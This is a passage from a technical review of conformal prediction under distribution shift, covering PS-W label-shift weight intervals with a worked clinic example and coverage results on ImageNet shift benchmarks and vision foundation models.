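The simplest way to estimate the new class frequencies is to count the classifier's predictions, but the classifier's mistakes distort this estimate. Suppose a clinic's model correctly labels 80% of sick patients and 95% of healthy ones. In a target population where 40% are sick, it labels 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 5% = 35% of patients as sick.

Black-box shift estimation, which Lipton and colleagues introduced in 2018, corrects the count with error rates measured on the source. Let c(i, j) be the share of source examples that belong to class j and receive the prediction i. These shares form the confusion matrix C. Let q(i) be the share of target examples that receive the prediction i, which requires no labels. Under label shift, the classifier makes the same mistakes within each class at the same rate. Each share in the matrix therefore changes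 only by the weight of its class, and

q(i) = c(i, 1)·w(1) + … + c(i, K)·w(K) for each of the K classes, or C·w = q.

If 10% of the clinic's source patients are sick, the two equations are:

- predicted healthy: 0.855·w(healthy) + 0.020·w(sick) = 0.65
- predicted sick: 0.045·w(healthy) + 0.080·w(sick) = 0.35

The solution is w(healthy) = 2/3 and w(sick) = 4, which gives the correct disease rate of 40%. The method needs only the predicted labels, so the classifier's probabilities can be inaccurate. However, the equations must have a single solution. If the model always predicts "healthy", the second equation becomes 0 = 0, and the disease rate cannot be estimated from the unlabelled scans.

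### Intervals for the weights

The shares in C and q are estimated from finite samples, and small errors in them can cause large errors in the weights. PS-W therefore computes a Clopper–Pearson interval for each share, a standard interval for a proportion that contains the true value with at least the requested probability at any sample size. It divides the allowed failure probability δ equally among the K² intervals for C, the K intervals for q and the final threshold, or K(K + 1) + 1 parts in total. With two classes and δ = 0.0005, each interval may fail with a probability of about 0.00007.

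If the clinic has 10,000 labelled source scans and 10,000 unlabelled target scans, and the observed shares happen to equal the true ones, the intervals are approximately:

| Share | Estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Source: healthy, predicted healthy | 0.855 | 0.841 to 0.869 |
| Source: sick, predicted healthy | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.026 |
| Source: healthy, predicted sick | 0.045 | 0.037 to 0.054 |
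| Source: sick, predicted sick | 0.080 | 0.070 to 0.091 |
| Target: predicted healthy | 0.650 | 0.631 to 0.669 |
| Target: predicted sick | 0.350 | 0.331 to 0.369 |

PS-W then solves the equations by Gaussian elimination, which subtracts a multiple of one equation from another to remove an unknown. It does each calculation twice, once with the interval ends that give the lowest result and once with those that give the highest.

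1. Subtracting a multiple of the first equation from the second removes w(healthy). The remaining coefficient of w(sick) is at least 0.070 − 0.054 × 0.026/0.841 = 0.0683 and at most 0.091 − 0.037 × 0.015/0.869 = 0.0904.
2. The right-hand side of the second equation is now at least 0.331 − 0.054 × 0.669/0.841 = 0.288 and at most 0.369 − 0.037 × 0.631/0.869 = 0.342.
3. The weight for sick patients therefore lies between 0.288/0.0904 = 3.19 and 0.342/0.0683 = 5.01.
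4. Putting this range back into the first equation gives a weight for healthy patients between 0.58 and 0.74.

Even with 10,000 scans from each population, the clinic can conclude only that the disease rate is between 32% and 50%. The strict confidence level accounts for much of this width.

The calculation can also fail, because it divides by the share of correct predictions for each class, and the lower end of that share's interval must stay above zero throughout. A rare class or a weak classifier can push it to zero or below, and PS-W then returns no prediction sets. Si and colleagues argue that a classifier with reasonable accuracy on every class will normally avoid this.

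### Calibrating for the worst weights

If the weights were known exactly, the clinic could turn its source data into a sample from the target by rejection sampling. For each calibration example, it draws a random number V between 0 and 1 and keeps the example if V ≤ w/b, where w is the weight of the example's class and b is the largest weight. The probability of keeping an example is therefore w/b. With weights of 4 and 2/3, the clinic keeps all 1,000 sick patients and about 1,500 of the 9,000 healthy ones, so 40% of the new sample is sick. (The 2023 preprint prints the inequality the wrong way round, as V ≥ w/b, which would discard every sick patient. The version published at the ICLR conference in 2024 corrects it.)

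Under label shift, the 2,500 remaining patients are independent draws from the target distribution, so the ordinary PAC threshold applies. With ε = 0.1 and a failure probability of δ/7, the prediction sets may miss the true label for at most 194 of these patients (7.8%).

PS-W has only intervals for the weights, so it uses the combination within them that produces the largest prediction sets. If the sets' errors are mostly on sick patients, it uses weights near 5.01 for sick patients and 0.58 for healthy ones. Rejection sampling then keeps 1,000 sick patients and about 1,040 healthy ones, so the clinic calibrates for a disease rate of 49% when the true rate is 40%. The sets are larger than necessary, but they meet the guarantee as long as the true weights lie within the intervals.

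The method applies a single threshold to every class, so its prediction sets for the news service could still omit the correct label more often for business articles than for sports articles.

### Five datasets with artificial shifts

Si and colleagues divided each dataset into training data, a source pool and a target pool. They trained or fine-tuned a classifier, then sampled from the two pools with replacement, at class frequencies they chose. The table gives the larger shift for each dataset. CDC Heart consists of health-survey answers used to predict heart attacks, and Entity-13 groups ImageNet photographs into 13 broad categories. ChestX-ray14 contains about 112,000 frontal chest X-rays of 30,000 patients, with labels for 14 diseases.

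| Dataset | Classes | Classifier | Source frequencies | Target frequencies | ε | Source, target and test draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDC Heart | 2 | Two-layer network | 94% and 6% | 63.6% and 36.4% | 0.1 | 42,000; 42,000; 9,750 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 10 | ResNet-50 | 10% each | One at 40%, nine at 6.7% | 0.1 | 27,000; 19,997; 19,997 |
| AG News | 4 | Electra | One at 7.7%, three at 30.8% | One at 62.5%, three at 12.5% | 0.05 | 26,000; 12,800; 12,800 |
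| Entity-13 | 13 | ResNet-50 | 7.7% each | One at 43.7%, the rest from 3.6% to 10.7% | 0.1 | 52,000; 21,000; 4,667 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 6 | CheXNet | One at 4.5%, five at 19.1% | One at 44.5%, five at 11.1% | 0.3 | 67,200; 35,200; 3,520 |

The ChestX-ray14 experiment excludes diseases with few examples and images with more than one disease. This leaves atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), effusion, infiltration, mass, nodule and pneumothorax. The class that rises from 4.5% to 44.5% is fifth in the paper's list, so it is nodule.

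The experiments also included smaller shifts on two datasets. The rarer class's share of CDC Heart rose from 6% to 8.7%. One class's share of CIFAR-10 rose from 10% to 18.2% in the preprint and to 11.8% in the published version. The published version also drops Entity-13 and adds CIFAR-100 in an appendix.

Every experiment ran 100 times with new draws. With δ = 0.0005, a valid method has about a 95% chance of keeping its true miss rate at or below ε in all 100 runs. A single clear violation is therefore evidence against a method.

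Si and colleagues chose ε so that the average prediction set would contain more than one label, since otherwise the classifier's single answer would be good enough. They therefore set ε = 0.3 on ChestX-ray14, so the main medical result guarantees only 70% coverage.

### Four simpler methods for comparison

Each of the four main baselines leaves out part of what PS-W does:

- **PS** computes an ordinary PAC threshold from the source data and ignores the shift.
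- **WCP** is the weighted conformal prediction of Podkopaev and Ramdas, here with estimated class weights. It aims for marginal coverage.
- **PS-R** uses rejection sampling but treats the estimated weights as if they were exact.
- **PS-C** computes the same weight intervals as PS-W but uses only the highest upper end, b. It then applies the ordinary PAC threshold to the source with a miss rate of ε/b.

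Only PS-C shares the PAC guarantee of PS-W. A miss in the source counts w times in the target, where w is the weight of its class. Since no weight exceeds b, the target miss rate is at most b times the source miss rate, so keeping the source miss rate at or below ε/b keeps the target miss rate at or below ε.

This bound treats every miss as if it belonged to the class that grew the most. On AG News the largest weight is 8.1, so PS-C has to reduce the source miss rate to 0.05/8.1, or 0.6%. But most source articles belong to classes with a weight of 0.41, where a miss counts for less in the target than in the source. Suppose a threshold misses 6.8% of business articles and 2% of the others. Its miss rate is 2.4% on the source and 5% on the target, so 2.4% on the source would be enough. PS-C requires a rate four times lower, which makes the sets larger for every kind of article.

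The same division shows how strict PS-C has to be on each dataset. These figures use the true largest weight, but in the experiments b was the upper end of an interval, which made the requirement slightly stricter.

| Shift | Largest weight | Permitted miss rate in the target | Miss rate PS-C needs on the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 9.9 | 30% | 3.0% |
| AG News | 8.1 | 5% | 0.6% |
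| CDC Heart, large | 6.1 | 10% | 1.6% |
| Entity-13 | 5.7 | 10% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10, large | 4.0 | 10% | 2.5% |
| CDC Heart, small | 1.5 | 10% | 6.9% |
| CIFAR-10, small (published version) | 1.2 | 10% | 8.5% |

When the shift is small, PS-C gives away little, so PS-W has little room to improve on it.

### Miss rates and set sizes

Si and colleagues report that PS-W satisfied the PAC guarantee in every experiment. PS-C did too, but under the large shifts its sets were larger than PS-W's on all five datasets. PS failed because it does not correct for the shift. PS-R corrects for the estimated class frequencies, but it also failed to keep the miss rate below ε reliably enough. This failure is the main evidence that the intervals are necessary.

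The paper presents these results as box plots and gives no miss rates or set sizes in its text, but the scales of the plots give a rough idea. On AG News, the miss-rate scale extends to 14%, so the worst method probably missed more than twice the permitted 5% of labels. On ChestX-ray14, it extends to 40%, compared with a permitted 30%. The set-size scale extends to two of the four labels on AG News and five of the six on ChestX-ray14. The largest X-ray sets, presumably those of PS-C, therefore seem to have excluded very few diagnoses, even though a 30% miss rate was allowed.

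On the small CIFAR-10 shift, PS-W met the guarantee, but its sets were about as large as those of PS-C. Si and colleagues attribute this to limited data and list small shifts and small calibration sets as limitations of the method. In the plots, the set-size scale extends to four labels for the small shift but only to two for the large one. This is puzzling because a smaller shift should need less correction and both experiments used 27,000 labelled draws.

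A large number of classes causes a similar problem. With the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, PS-W has to divide δ into 10,101 parts, so each interval is allowed a failure probability of only about 0.00000005. This makes the intervals very wide, and the errors accumulate through 99 rounds of elimination. Si and colleagues used 270,000 labelled draws and still describe the sets as quite conservative, with a size scale that extends to 30 labels. PS-W did produce smaller sets than PS-C.

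Two further comparisons on CDC Heart tested methods that don't need class weights. One computed a separate PAC threshold for each class. If every class is covered 90% of the time, so is any mixture of them, regardless of how the class proportions shift. This method roughly met the target, but its sets were larger than those of PS-W because per-class coverage is a stricter requirement than marginal coverage. The other kept the ordinary threshold and switched to APS scores. This improved coverage under the small shift but did not satisfy the guarantee.

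### Resampled images and real patients

Si and colleagues drew from each class at random, so the inputs within a class had nearly the same distribution in the source and the target, and the label-shift assumption held by design. The experiments therefore test whether the algorithm works and how large its prediction sets are when the assumption is true, but not whether a real change in disease rates meets the assumption. In an outbreak, for instance, doctors might start to X-ray patients with milder symptoms, and the scans of sick patients would then look different.

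Removing X-rays with several diseases also made the task easier than clinical work. A patient with both an effusion and an infiltration has two correct labels, but the guarantee applies to a single correct label. The six remaining classes are all abnormal findings, so the experiment resembles a case where the doctor already knows that the patient has exactly one of six conditions.

The sample sizes overstate the amount of medical data. Only part of the 112,000 images was available for calibration after the removals and the division into training, source and target sets. Drawing 67,200 times with replacement from what remained must have selected many images more than once. Even if the pool held 67,200 different images, such a sample would include only about 63% of them. The draws are independent samples from the pool, so the theorem applies to the pool. But drawing an image three times gives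 no more information about new patients than drawing it once, and all 100 repetitions used the same dataset.

There are also almost four images per patient on average. The paper does not say whether each patient's images were kept in the same split. If they were not, scans of the same person could appear in the training, calibration and test sets, and the classifier would look better than it would on new patients.

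WCP's failure under the PAC criterion does not show that it failed to meet its own guarantee, which Si and colleagues acknowledge is different. WCP targets marginal coverage, which is an average over calibration sets, so about half of those sets will give coverage below 95%. On AG News, 26,000 weighted source articles are equivalent to about 5,000 unweighted ones, so with perfect weights, coverage would vary between runs by roughly a third of a percentage point. WCP would then violate the PAC criterion in many of the 100 runs, but rarely by as much as one point. Testing WCP against its own guarantee would require its average miss rate.

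### Tighter intervals and a natural shift

Two recent papers on predicting numerical properties of molecules show that estimated weights remain a problem. *Conformal Prediction for Molecular Properties under Label Shift* (2026) estimates the weights by black-box shift estimation or one of two alternatives, then computes a weighted threshold. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) adjust the conformal score itself in *Split Conformal Prediction with Label-Shift-Adjusted Bayesian Scores*. All the methods they compared lost some coverage under stronger shifts because the weights came from pseudo-labels, a model's own predictions treated as true values.

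In *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, Li, Han and Ma (2026) keep the approach of PS-W but replace its Gaussian elimination, which they consider too conservative to be of much practical use. In the clinic example, elimination gave 0.288/0.0904 as the lowest weight for sick patients. This bound is imprecise because it relies on two incompatible values for the share of source patients who are healthy but predicted sick, 5.4% in calculating 0.288 and 3.7% in calculating 0.0904.

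Their method looks for weights that are consistent with a single choice of values inside the intervals. A set of weights qualifies if, in every equation, the highest possible left-hand side is at least the lowest possible q and the lowest possible left-hand side is at most the highest possible q. These conditions are linear inequalities, so linear programming can find the lowest and highest possible weight for each class. Li and colleagues prove that the resulting intervals are never wider than those from elimination and have the same confidence level.

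For the clinic, the interval for sick patients shrinks only slightly, from 3.19–5.01 to 3.20–4.97. The gain increases with the number of classes, because each round of elimination adds new inconsistencies. On synthetic data, the elimination intervals were on average about 1.2 times as wide as those from linear programming with two classes, and about 1,900 times as wide with 200 classes or more.

Li and colleagues build prediction sets using the highest threshold that any of the remaining weights would give. Marginal coverage on the target is then at least 1 − α − δ, where δ is the probability that the true weights lie outside the region. They also give a PAC version.

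They compared several versions on AG News, N24News (articles with photographs, in 24 classes) and two image datasets. For each dataset, they tested 56 combinations of shift and sample size, running each one 1,000 times. On N24News, where the target was 90% coverage, treating the estimated weights as exact led to lower coverage under the most extreme shifts. All three interval-based methods kept coverage above 90%. Results on the other datasets, including AG News, followed a similar pattern.

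Using separate weight intervals for each class, whether from elimination or linear programming, produced much larger prediction sets than using the true weights. This is because the intervals allow combinations of weights that the equations rule out, such as the highest value for every class at once. Excluding these combinations brought the sets close to the size obtained with the true weights. But Li and colleagues approximated the threshold for this version by testing 1,000 random combinations, which can miss the worst one. As implemented, it therefore lacks the proven guarantee that the version with separate intervals has.

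They also tested a naturally occurring shift, using objects cropped from nuImages, a dataset of street photographs from Singapore and Boston. The objects fall into 15 classes. They trained and calibrated on Singapore and tested on Boston. Cars made up 40% of the objects in Singapore and 56% in Boston, while trailers rose from 0.15% to 3.8%, which gives trailers a weight of 26.

Coverage in Boston was below 90% even when the weights were computed from the true class frequencies for both cities. Those weights would have been enough if only the class frequencies had differed, so the objects within the classes must have changed too. The interval-based methods did cover more than 90%, but the theorem does not explain this because its assumption was false. Their prediction sets were large enough to compensate for part of an error they were not designed to handle. Li and colleagues point out that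 this protection shrinks as the samples grow. The intervals then narrow around the true weights, which gave too little coverage.

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that no method can find the right threshold for every class without target labels if inputs and labels may change together in any way. PS-W and its successors avoid this limit only by assuming label shift.

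## Image benchmarks: coverage and set size without correction

The standard ImageNet benchmarks for distribution shift keep some or all of the classes and change what the images look like, unlike the simulations of label shift. ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 categories, and researchers test classifiers on its 50,000 validation images. To measure the effect of a shift, they compute the threshold from ImageNet photographs, then use the same threshold on a different collection and check how often the prediction sets contain the true label.

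Kasa and Taylor published the first large study of this kind in 2023. They calibrated on half of the validation images and used the other half as an unshifted test, then averaged the results over ten random splits. With 25,000 calibration images, the luck of the draw changes coverage by only about 0.2 percentage points, far less than most of the losses they found. They used four shifted collections:

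- ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 new photographs in the same 1,000 classes, from a team that copied the original collection procedure as closely as it could. The shift is small, and Kasa and Taylor concede that it is hard to prove there is one.
- ImageNet-C consists of the validation images with artificial damage at five levels of severity. The study used Gaussian noise, motion blur, and changes in brightness and contrast.
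- ImageNet-R has 30,000 drawings, cartoons and other renditions of objects from 200 of the classes.
- ImageNet-A has 7,500 unaltered photographs, also from 200 classes, that people recognize but the network ResNet-50 gets wrong.

ImageNet-C comes closest to a covariate shift, because its corruptions do not change what a photograph shows. But hardly any uncorrupted photographs resemble the severely corrupted ones, so the importance weights would be enormous or infinite.

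### Results with the original threshold

The table shows two of the six networks the study tested. ResNet-50, a convolutional network, was the least accurate of the six, and ViT-B, a transformer also trained on a larger version of ImageNet, was the most accurate. Each cell gives coverage, with the average set size in parentheses. The target coverage is 90%, and the ImageNet-C rows are averages over the five severity levels.

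| Test images | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50, LAC | ResNet-50, APS | ViT-B accuracy | ViT-B, LAC | ViT-B, APS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 89.9% (2.05) | 89.9% (9.1) | 84.6% | 90.0% (1.19) | 90.0% (4.6) |
| ImageNet-V2 | 63.2% | 80.9% (2.46) | 86.3% (15.8) | 74.0% | 80.5% (1.22) | 87.7% (9.1) |
| ImageNet-C, brightness | 65.0% | 82.7% (2.52) | 90.2% (28.4) | 79.3% | 85.6% (1.22) | 89.9% (8.3) |
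| ImageNet-C, motion blur | 36.2% | 52.8% (3.10) | 86.4% (117.8) | 66.6% | 71.8% (1.16) | 89.4% (27.1) |
| ImageNet-C, Gaussian noise | 32.9% | 48.5% (2.94) | 81.5% (114.9) | 67.4% | 72.8% (1.16) | 91.2% (34.1) |
| ImageNet-C, contrast | 35.7% | 51.2% (2.66) | 87.8% (177.8) | 65.1% | 68.2% (1.04) | 91.3% (82.5) |
| ImageNet-R | 36.2% | 50.4% (3.37) | 71.0% (26.6) | 56.8% | 58.1% (0.95) | 83.6% (27.5) |
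| ImageNet-A | 0.03% | 2.9% (3.08) | 20.3% (16.1) | 43.1% | 48.6% (1.20) | 80.3% (16.4) |

With LAC, both networks missed the coverage target on every shifted dataset. Even on ImageNet-V2, which was meant to reproduce the original, the share of true labels missing from the prediction sets rose from 10% to 19%.

Coverage on ImageNet-C varied widely around the averages. ViT-B's LAC sets covered 85% of the images at the mildest change in contrast but 28% at the most severe, where ResNet-50's covered 7%. Changes in brightness reduced coverage much less, and ViT-B's sets still covered 82% at the most severe level.

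ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassifies, so ResNet-50's accuracy on it had to be close to zero, and its 3% in the table is a poor guide to ordinary use. ViT-B's 49% is a fairer measure of the dataset's difficulty, though the photographs were still chosen because a network failed on them. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A have only 200 classes, so their set sizes are not comparable with those in the other rows.

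Earlier, smaller tests also found that coverage fell under distribution shift. In *Test-time recalibration of conformal predictors under distribution shift based on unlabeled examples*, Yilmaz and Heckel (2022) calibrated on ImageNet for 90% coverage and tested on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains sketches of the same 1,000 classes. APS covered 64% of the sketches, while LAC and RAPS covered 38%. They observed that scores that produce smaller sets tend to lose more coverage. In another test, the calibration and test images showed different breeds of the same animals, and APS coverage fell to 68%.

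### Sets that shrink as coverage falls

Kasa and Taylor conclude that prediction sets grow under distribution shift, and they treat this growth as a sign that the network has become less certain. Their results for ViT-B with LAC do not fit that conclusion. When the contrast changed, the average set shrank from 1.19 labels to 1.04 while coverage fell from 90% to 68%. The sets also shrank slightly under noise and motion blur. A hospital or company that tracked only average set size would think its classifier had become slightly more certain.

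APS behaved very differently on the same images. It kept coverage at 91%, but its sets grew from 4.6 labels to 83.

The difference arises because LAC uses each label's probability on its own, while APS uses a running total. Suppose the LAC threshold is 0.8, so a label needs a probability of at least 0.2 to be included, and the APS threshold is 0.9. The table shows the results for three images as the network becomes less certain.

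| Image | Probabilities | Labels with LAC | Labels with APS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.85, 0.04, then eleven labels at 0.01 | 1 | 3 |
| Ambiguous | 0.45, 0.30, then 25 labels at 0.01 | 2 | 17 |
| Washed out | 100 labels at 0.01 | 0 | 90 |

A LAC set gains labels when the classifier is slightly uncertain, but it is empty when the classifier is so uncertain that no label reaches the cut-off. These effects can offset each other in the average set size. For example, suppose clear images each get one label, and damage leaves 10% of them with two labels and 20% with none. The average set size falls only from 1 to 0.9, but coverage cannot exceed 80%. On ImageNet-R, ViT-B's sets averaged 0.95 labels, so at least 5% of them were empty.

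An empty prediction set is a useful warning if the user sees it, but a confident mistake produces a set with a single wrong label, which gives no warning. The published averages do not separate the two cases, so it is unclear how much of the lost coverage a user could have noticed.

On ImageNet-R, the LAC sets were almost useless as lists of alternatives, because they contained the true label only slightly more often than the model's best guess was right. For ViT-B, the best guess was right 56.8% of the time and the sets contained the true label 58.1% of the time. On the original photographs, the figures were 84.6% and 90.0%.

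APS avoids empty sets on washed-out images only because the network spreads its probability widely. If the network gives high probability to wrong labels, the running total passes the threshold after a few labels and APS fails as well. Kasa and Taylor also tested ImageNet-W, which adds a translucent watermark to each validation image, because earlier research had found that networks rely on such watermarks as a shortcut. ResNet-50 classified 49% of the watermarked images correctly, compared with 36% of the images with altered contrast. Yet its APS sets covered only 73% of the watermarked images, compared with 88% of those with altered contrast. The watermark probably caused errors without making the network spread its probability widely, since the sets averaged 13 labels under the watermark and 178 under the change in contrast. ViT-B was less affected, and its APS sets covered 91% of the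 watermarked images with nine labels on average.

The size of APS prediction sets also depends heavily on how the network was trained. For DeiT-S, a transformer trained only on the standard ImageNet classes, the sets averaged 91 labels per image even without a shift. Under motion blur, they covered 93% of the images but averaged 253 labels, a quarter of all the classes.

RAPS falls between the two. With ViT-B, it covered 79% of the images with altered contrast and 68% of ImageNet-R, using sets of about three labels in both cases. At a threshold of 1, its penalty of 0.1 for each rank after the second would exclude every label from the twelfth onwards, however flat the probabilities are. This limit keeps the sets small but also prevents them from growing enough to maintain coverage under a severe shift.

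The RAPS results for the ResNets are harder to trust. ResNet-50's RAPS sets shrank from 3.78 labels on ImageNet to 2.25 on ImageNet-V2, even though its LAC and APS sets both grew, and flatter probabilities should enlarge RAPS sets too. For Gaussian noise, ResNet-50's RAPS coverage is 49% in the paper's summary but averages 64% across the paper's results for the five severity levels. Some runs may have used different penalties.

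### Smaller sets and better networks

Training a network to produce small prediction sets did not make the sets more robust. Conformal training, which Stutz and colleagues introduced in 2022, simulates conformal prediction during training. It splits each batch of training images in two, computes a threshold from one half and builds sets for the other. The network learns to make these sets smaller while keeping the true label in them. Ordinary sorting gives no useful training signal, so the method replaces it with a smooth approximation.

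Kasa and Taylor compared this method with ordinary training, starting both from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. They used a coverage target of 99%.

| Training | Test images | Accuracy | Coverage | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ImageNet | 76.9% | 99% | 32.2 |
| Conformal | ImageNet | 72.4% | 99% | 29.9 |
| Ordinary | ImageNet-V2 | 64.7% | 97% | 50.8 |
| Conformal | ImageNet-V2 | 60.5% | 97% | 47.0 |

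Conformal training made the sets about 7% smaller on both collections, but accuracy fell by more than four points. Coverage on ImageNet-V2 was the same with either method. The drop in coverage from 99% to 97% tripled the number of missed labels, even though the sets contained around 50 labels. *Adapting Prediction Sets to Distribution Shifts Without Labels* (2024), a later paper by Kasa, Taylor and others, instead uses unlabelled target images to adjust the sets.

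More accurate networks usually kept more of their coverage, especially when the damage was severe. At the second most severe change in contrast, ViT-B's LAC sets covered 64% of the images and ResNet-50's covered 30%. But on ImageNet-V2, higher accuracy did not help LAC. Its coverage stayed between 80.5% and 81.5% across the six networks, whose accuracy ranged from 63% to 74%.

This is probably because a better network can be calibrated to 90% coverage on ImageNet with a stricter threshold, which makes its sets smaller rather than raising its coverage. After the shift, coverage depends mainly on how much worse the network performs than it did on the calibration images, not on its overall accuracy. ResNet-50 and ViT-B lost similar amounts of accuracy between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, 13 and 11 points respectively.

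### Foundation models

Vision foundation models are pretrained on very large image collections. Many were trained on sketches, cartoons and poor photographs, so they might lose less coverage under distribution shift than networks trained only on ImageNet. Fillioux, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2024), in *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?*, tested 17 foundation models with LAC, APS and RAPS. They froze each model and trained a single-layer linear classifier on top.

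For the distribution shifts, they calibrated on ImageNet and reported detailed results for three models. DINOv2-B, a transformer, and VICReg, a convolutional network, were both trained on images without labels. CLIP, here with a ViT-B transformer, was trained to match images with their captions. The table again gives coverage, with the average set size in parentheses.

| Test images | DINOv2-B, LAC | DINOv2-B, APS | CLIP, LAC | CLIP, APS | VICReg, LAC | VICReg, APS |
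|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 90.0% (1.36) | 90.0% (7.5) | 90.0% (3.03) | 90.1% (9.5) | 90.0% (3.08) | 90.0% (13.5) |
| ImageNet-V2 | 87.9% (1.38) | 89.2% (9.5) | 87.7% (2.88) | 86.4% (6.8) | 86.7% (3.15) | 87.1% (12.5) |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 88.4% (1.35) | 90.4% (10.9) | 87.7% (3.16) | 90.0% (13.0) | 82.6% (3.49) | 87.9% (22.0) |
| ImageNet-R | 86.7% (1.31) | 91.0% (7.5) | 89.3% (3.38) | 93.0% (11.9) | 76.1% (5.84) | 89.7% (27.4) |
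| ImageNet-A | 64.6% (1.63) | 89.7% (25.3) | 64.8% (6.79) | 91.2% (39.4) | 53.1% (8.43) | 87.9% (59.8) |

These losses are much smaller than those of ordinary ImageNet networks. With LAC, DINOv2-B covered 87% of ImageNet-R, compared with 58% for the earlier ViT-B. The two transformers also did better than VICReg on every shifted dataset with LAC. ImageNet-A remained difficult for all three models, and APS came close to the target on it only by returning 25 to 60 labels.

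CLIP's APS sets covered only 86% of ImageNet-V2, so Fillioux and colleagues are too generous when they say in their abstract that APS does not violate the coverage guarantee in several challenging settings. The sets also shrank, from 9.5 labels to 6.8. APS sets, like LAC sets, can therefore give false reassurance when a model becomes more confident on images that it gets wrong more often.

It is also unclear how large the shift was in these experiments. The paper says that the researchers adapted each model to ImageNet, but also that they tested it on "the ImageNet version used for adaptation" and repeated this for every version. If they trained the linear layer for ImageNet-R on ImageNet-R images, the classifier had already been fitted to the target distribution, and only the threshold came from different data. That would make the test much easier than Kasa and Taylor's, and comparing the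 two sets of results would not show how much foundation models help.

Without a distribution shift, APS sets averaged 38.8 labels per image for an ordinary ViT-B trained on ImageNet labels and 9.5 for CLIP, even though the ViT-B was more accurate (76% compared with 72%). How a model is trained can therefore affect the size of APS sets more than its accuracy does.

### Do larger models close the gap?

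Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, avoid the uncertainty about adaptation by using models that never train on the test classes. They mainly examine the coverage of individual classes, but also report marginal coverage for CLIP and two similar families, OpenCLIP and SigLIP. These models classify an image by comparing it with a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog". Sharma and Dutta calibrated on half of the ImageNet validation images and kept the threshold fixed, except for ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, where they calibrated on the 200 relevant classes.

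With APS and the smallest model of each family, coverage was 87% to 89% on ImageNet-V2, 86% on ImageNet-Sketch and 88% to 91% on ImageNet-R. On ImageNet-A it ranged from 65% for OpenCLIP to 82% for CLIP. Coverage was lower with LAC, at 77% to 84% on ImageNet-Sketch and 29% to 45% on ImageNet-A. Fillioux and colleagues reported 65% for CLIP with LAC on ImageNet-A, well above that range, which would fit the suspicion that their classifiers had learned from target images.

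Sharma and Dutta then repeated the test with larger models. The table shows the change from the smallest to the largest model in each family, using APS with a 90% coverage target.

| Family | Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch | Coverage on ImageNet-Sketch | Accuracy on ImageNet-A | Coverage on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 48% to 61% | 86% to 85% | 50% to 77% | 82% to 87% |
| OpenCLIP | 56% to 67% | 86% to 86% | 38% to 59% | 65% to 74% |
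| SigLIP | 66% to 73% | 87% to 86% | 44% to 80% | 74% to 88% |

On sketches, larger models were much more accurate but covered no more of the true labels. Their prediction sets were smaller instead, as with the ImageNet networks. CLIP's sets shrank from 26.7 labels to 15.2. On ImageNet-A, larger models had higher coverage, but no model reached 90%.

Across the nine models, those whose median APS score for the true label rose least from ImageNet to ImageNet-A always had the best coverage on ImageNet-A. The increase was 0.17 for the smallest SigLIP model and 0.01 for the largest. This pattern describes the failure more than it explains it, because coverage is by definition the share of true-label scores below the threshold. But it confirms that a stronger model helps only if it narrows the difference in scores between the calibration images and the new ones.

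Different training data did not close the coverage gap either. Sharma and Dutta compared six models of the same size trained on different image collections. The models' APS coverage on ImageNet-Sketch was between 84% and 87%, although the best of them reached 75% accuracy on ImageNet. The CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP papers date from 2021 to 2023, so newer vision models might do better.

Coverage alone would also make some of these models look better than they are. SigLIP scores each label separately, and the scores do not add up to one, so the running total that APS uses has no clear meaning. Applying APS directly to these scores gave 94% coverage on ImageNet-V2, but the sets averaged 721 of the 1,000 labels. For the results above, the researchers first converted the scores with a softmax. CLIP and SigLIP then had nearly the same coverage on ImageNet-Sketch, but CLIP's sets were almost three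 times as large because its probabilities are more spread out.

Larger prediction sets did not always maintain coverage. Sharma and Dutta added noise, blur and compression to 5,000 ImageNet photographs. APS coverage fell between the mildest and most severe damage, from 91% to 87% for CLIP and from 89% to 70% for SigLIP. Under the strongest Gaussian noise, SigLIP's sets averaged well over a hundred labels but contained the true label only 53% of the time.

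## Experiments with methods that adapt the sets to new data

With enough labelled images from the target, a user could compute a new threshold and restore the guarantee. Researchers have also tried methods that use only unlabelled target inputs, an assumed limit on the shift, true labels that arrive after each prediction, or a small labelled sample. Their results are hard to compare. Some studies chose a method's settings using target labels that a user would not have. Others report good coverage on a few benchmarks without proving that it will hold on other benchmarks.

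Higher coverage also tends to come from larger sets. When methods use the same score and a single threshold, raising the threshold can add labels to a set but can't replace a wrong label with the right one. Two methods that reach the same threshold return identical sets. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, checked this on distorted images of handwritten digits from MNIST. They adjusted each method until it covered 80% of the digits. At medium distortion, their own method, which uses no target labels, and recalibration on labelled target images both needed 3.11 labels per digit. Such methods differ only in how close their thresholds are to the right one. A method has to change the scores to get smaller sets at the same coverage.

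### Importance weights from unlabelled inputs

Exact importance weights restore coverage under covariate shift, but a user has to estimate them from unlabelled inputs. The estimates become unstable when source and target barely overlap, and with images this happens easily. Suppose a network summarizes each image in d independent numbers, each with a standard normal distribution in the source. In the target, every number is half a standard deviation higher on average. The two distributions of any single number overlap heavily, but for the image as a whole, n calibration examples have an effective sample size of about

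n · e^(−d/4).

For 10,000 calibration images, that is about 7,800 when d = 1, 820 when d = 10 and 67 when d = 20. Image networks often use hundreds or more of such numbers. These figures assume exact weights, and estimating them adds further error.

Capping the largest weights makes the threshold more stable but corrects only part of the shift. Kernel mean matching avoids estimating the two densities by choosing weights that bring the source averages of many features close to the target averages. It still needs source examples similar to the target ones.

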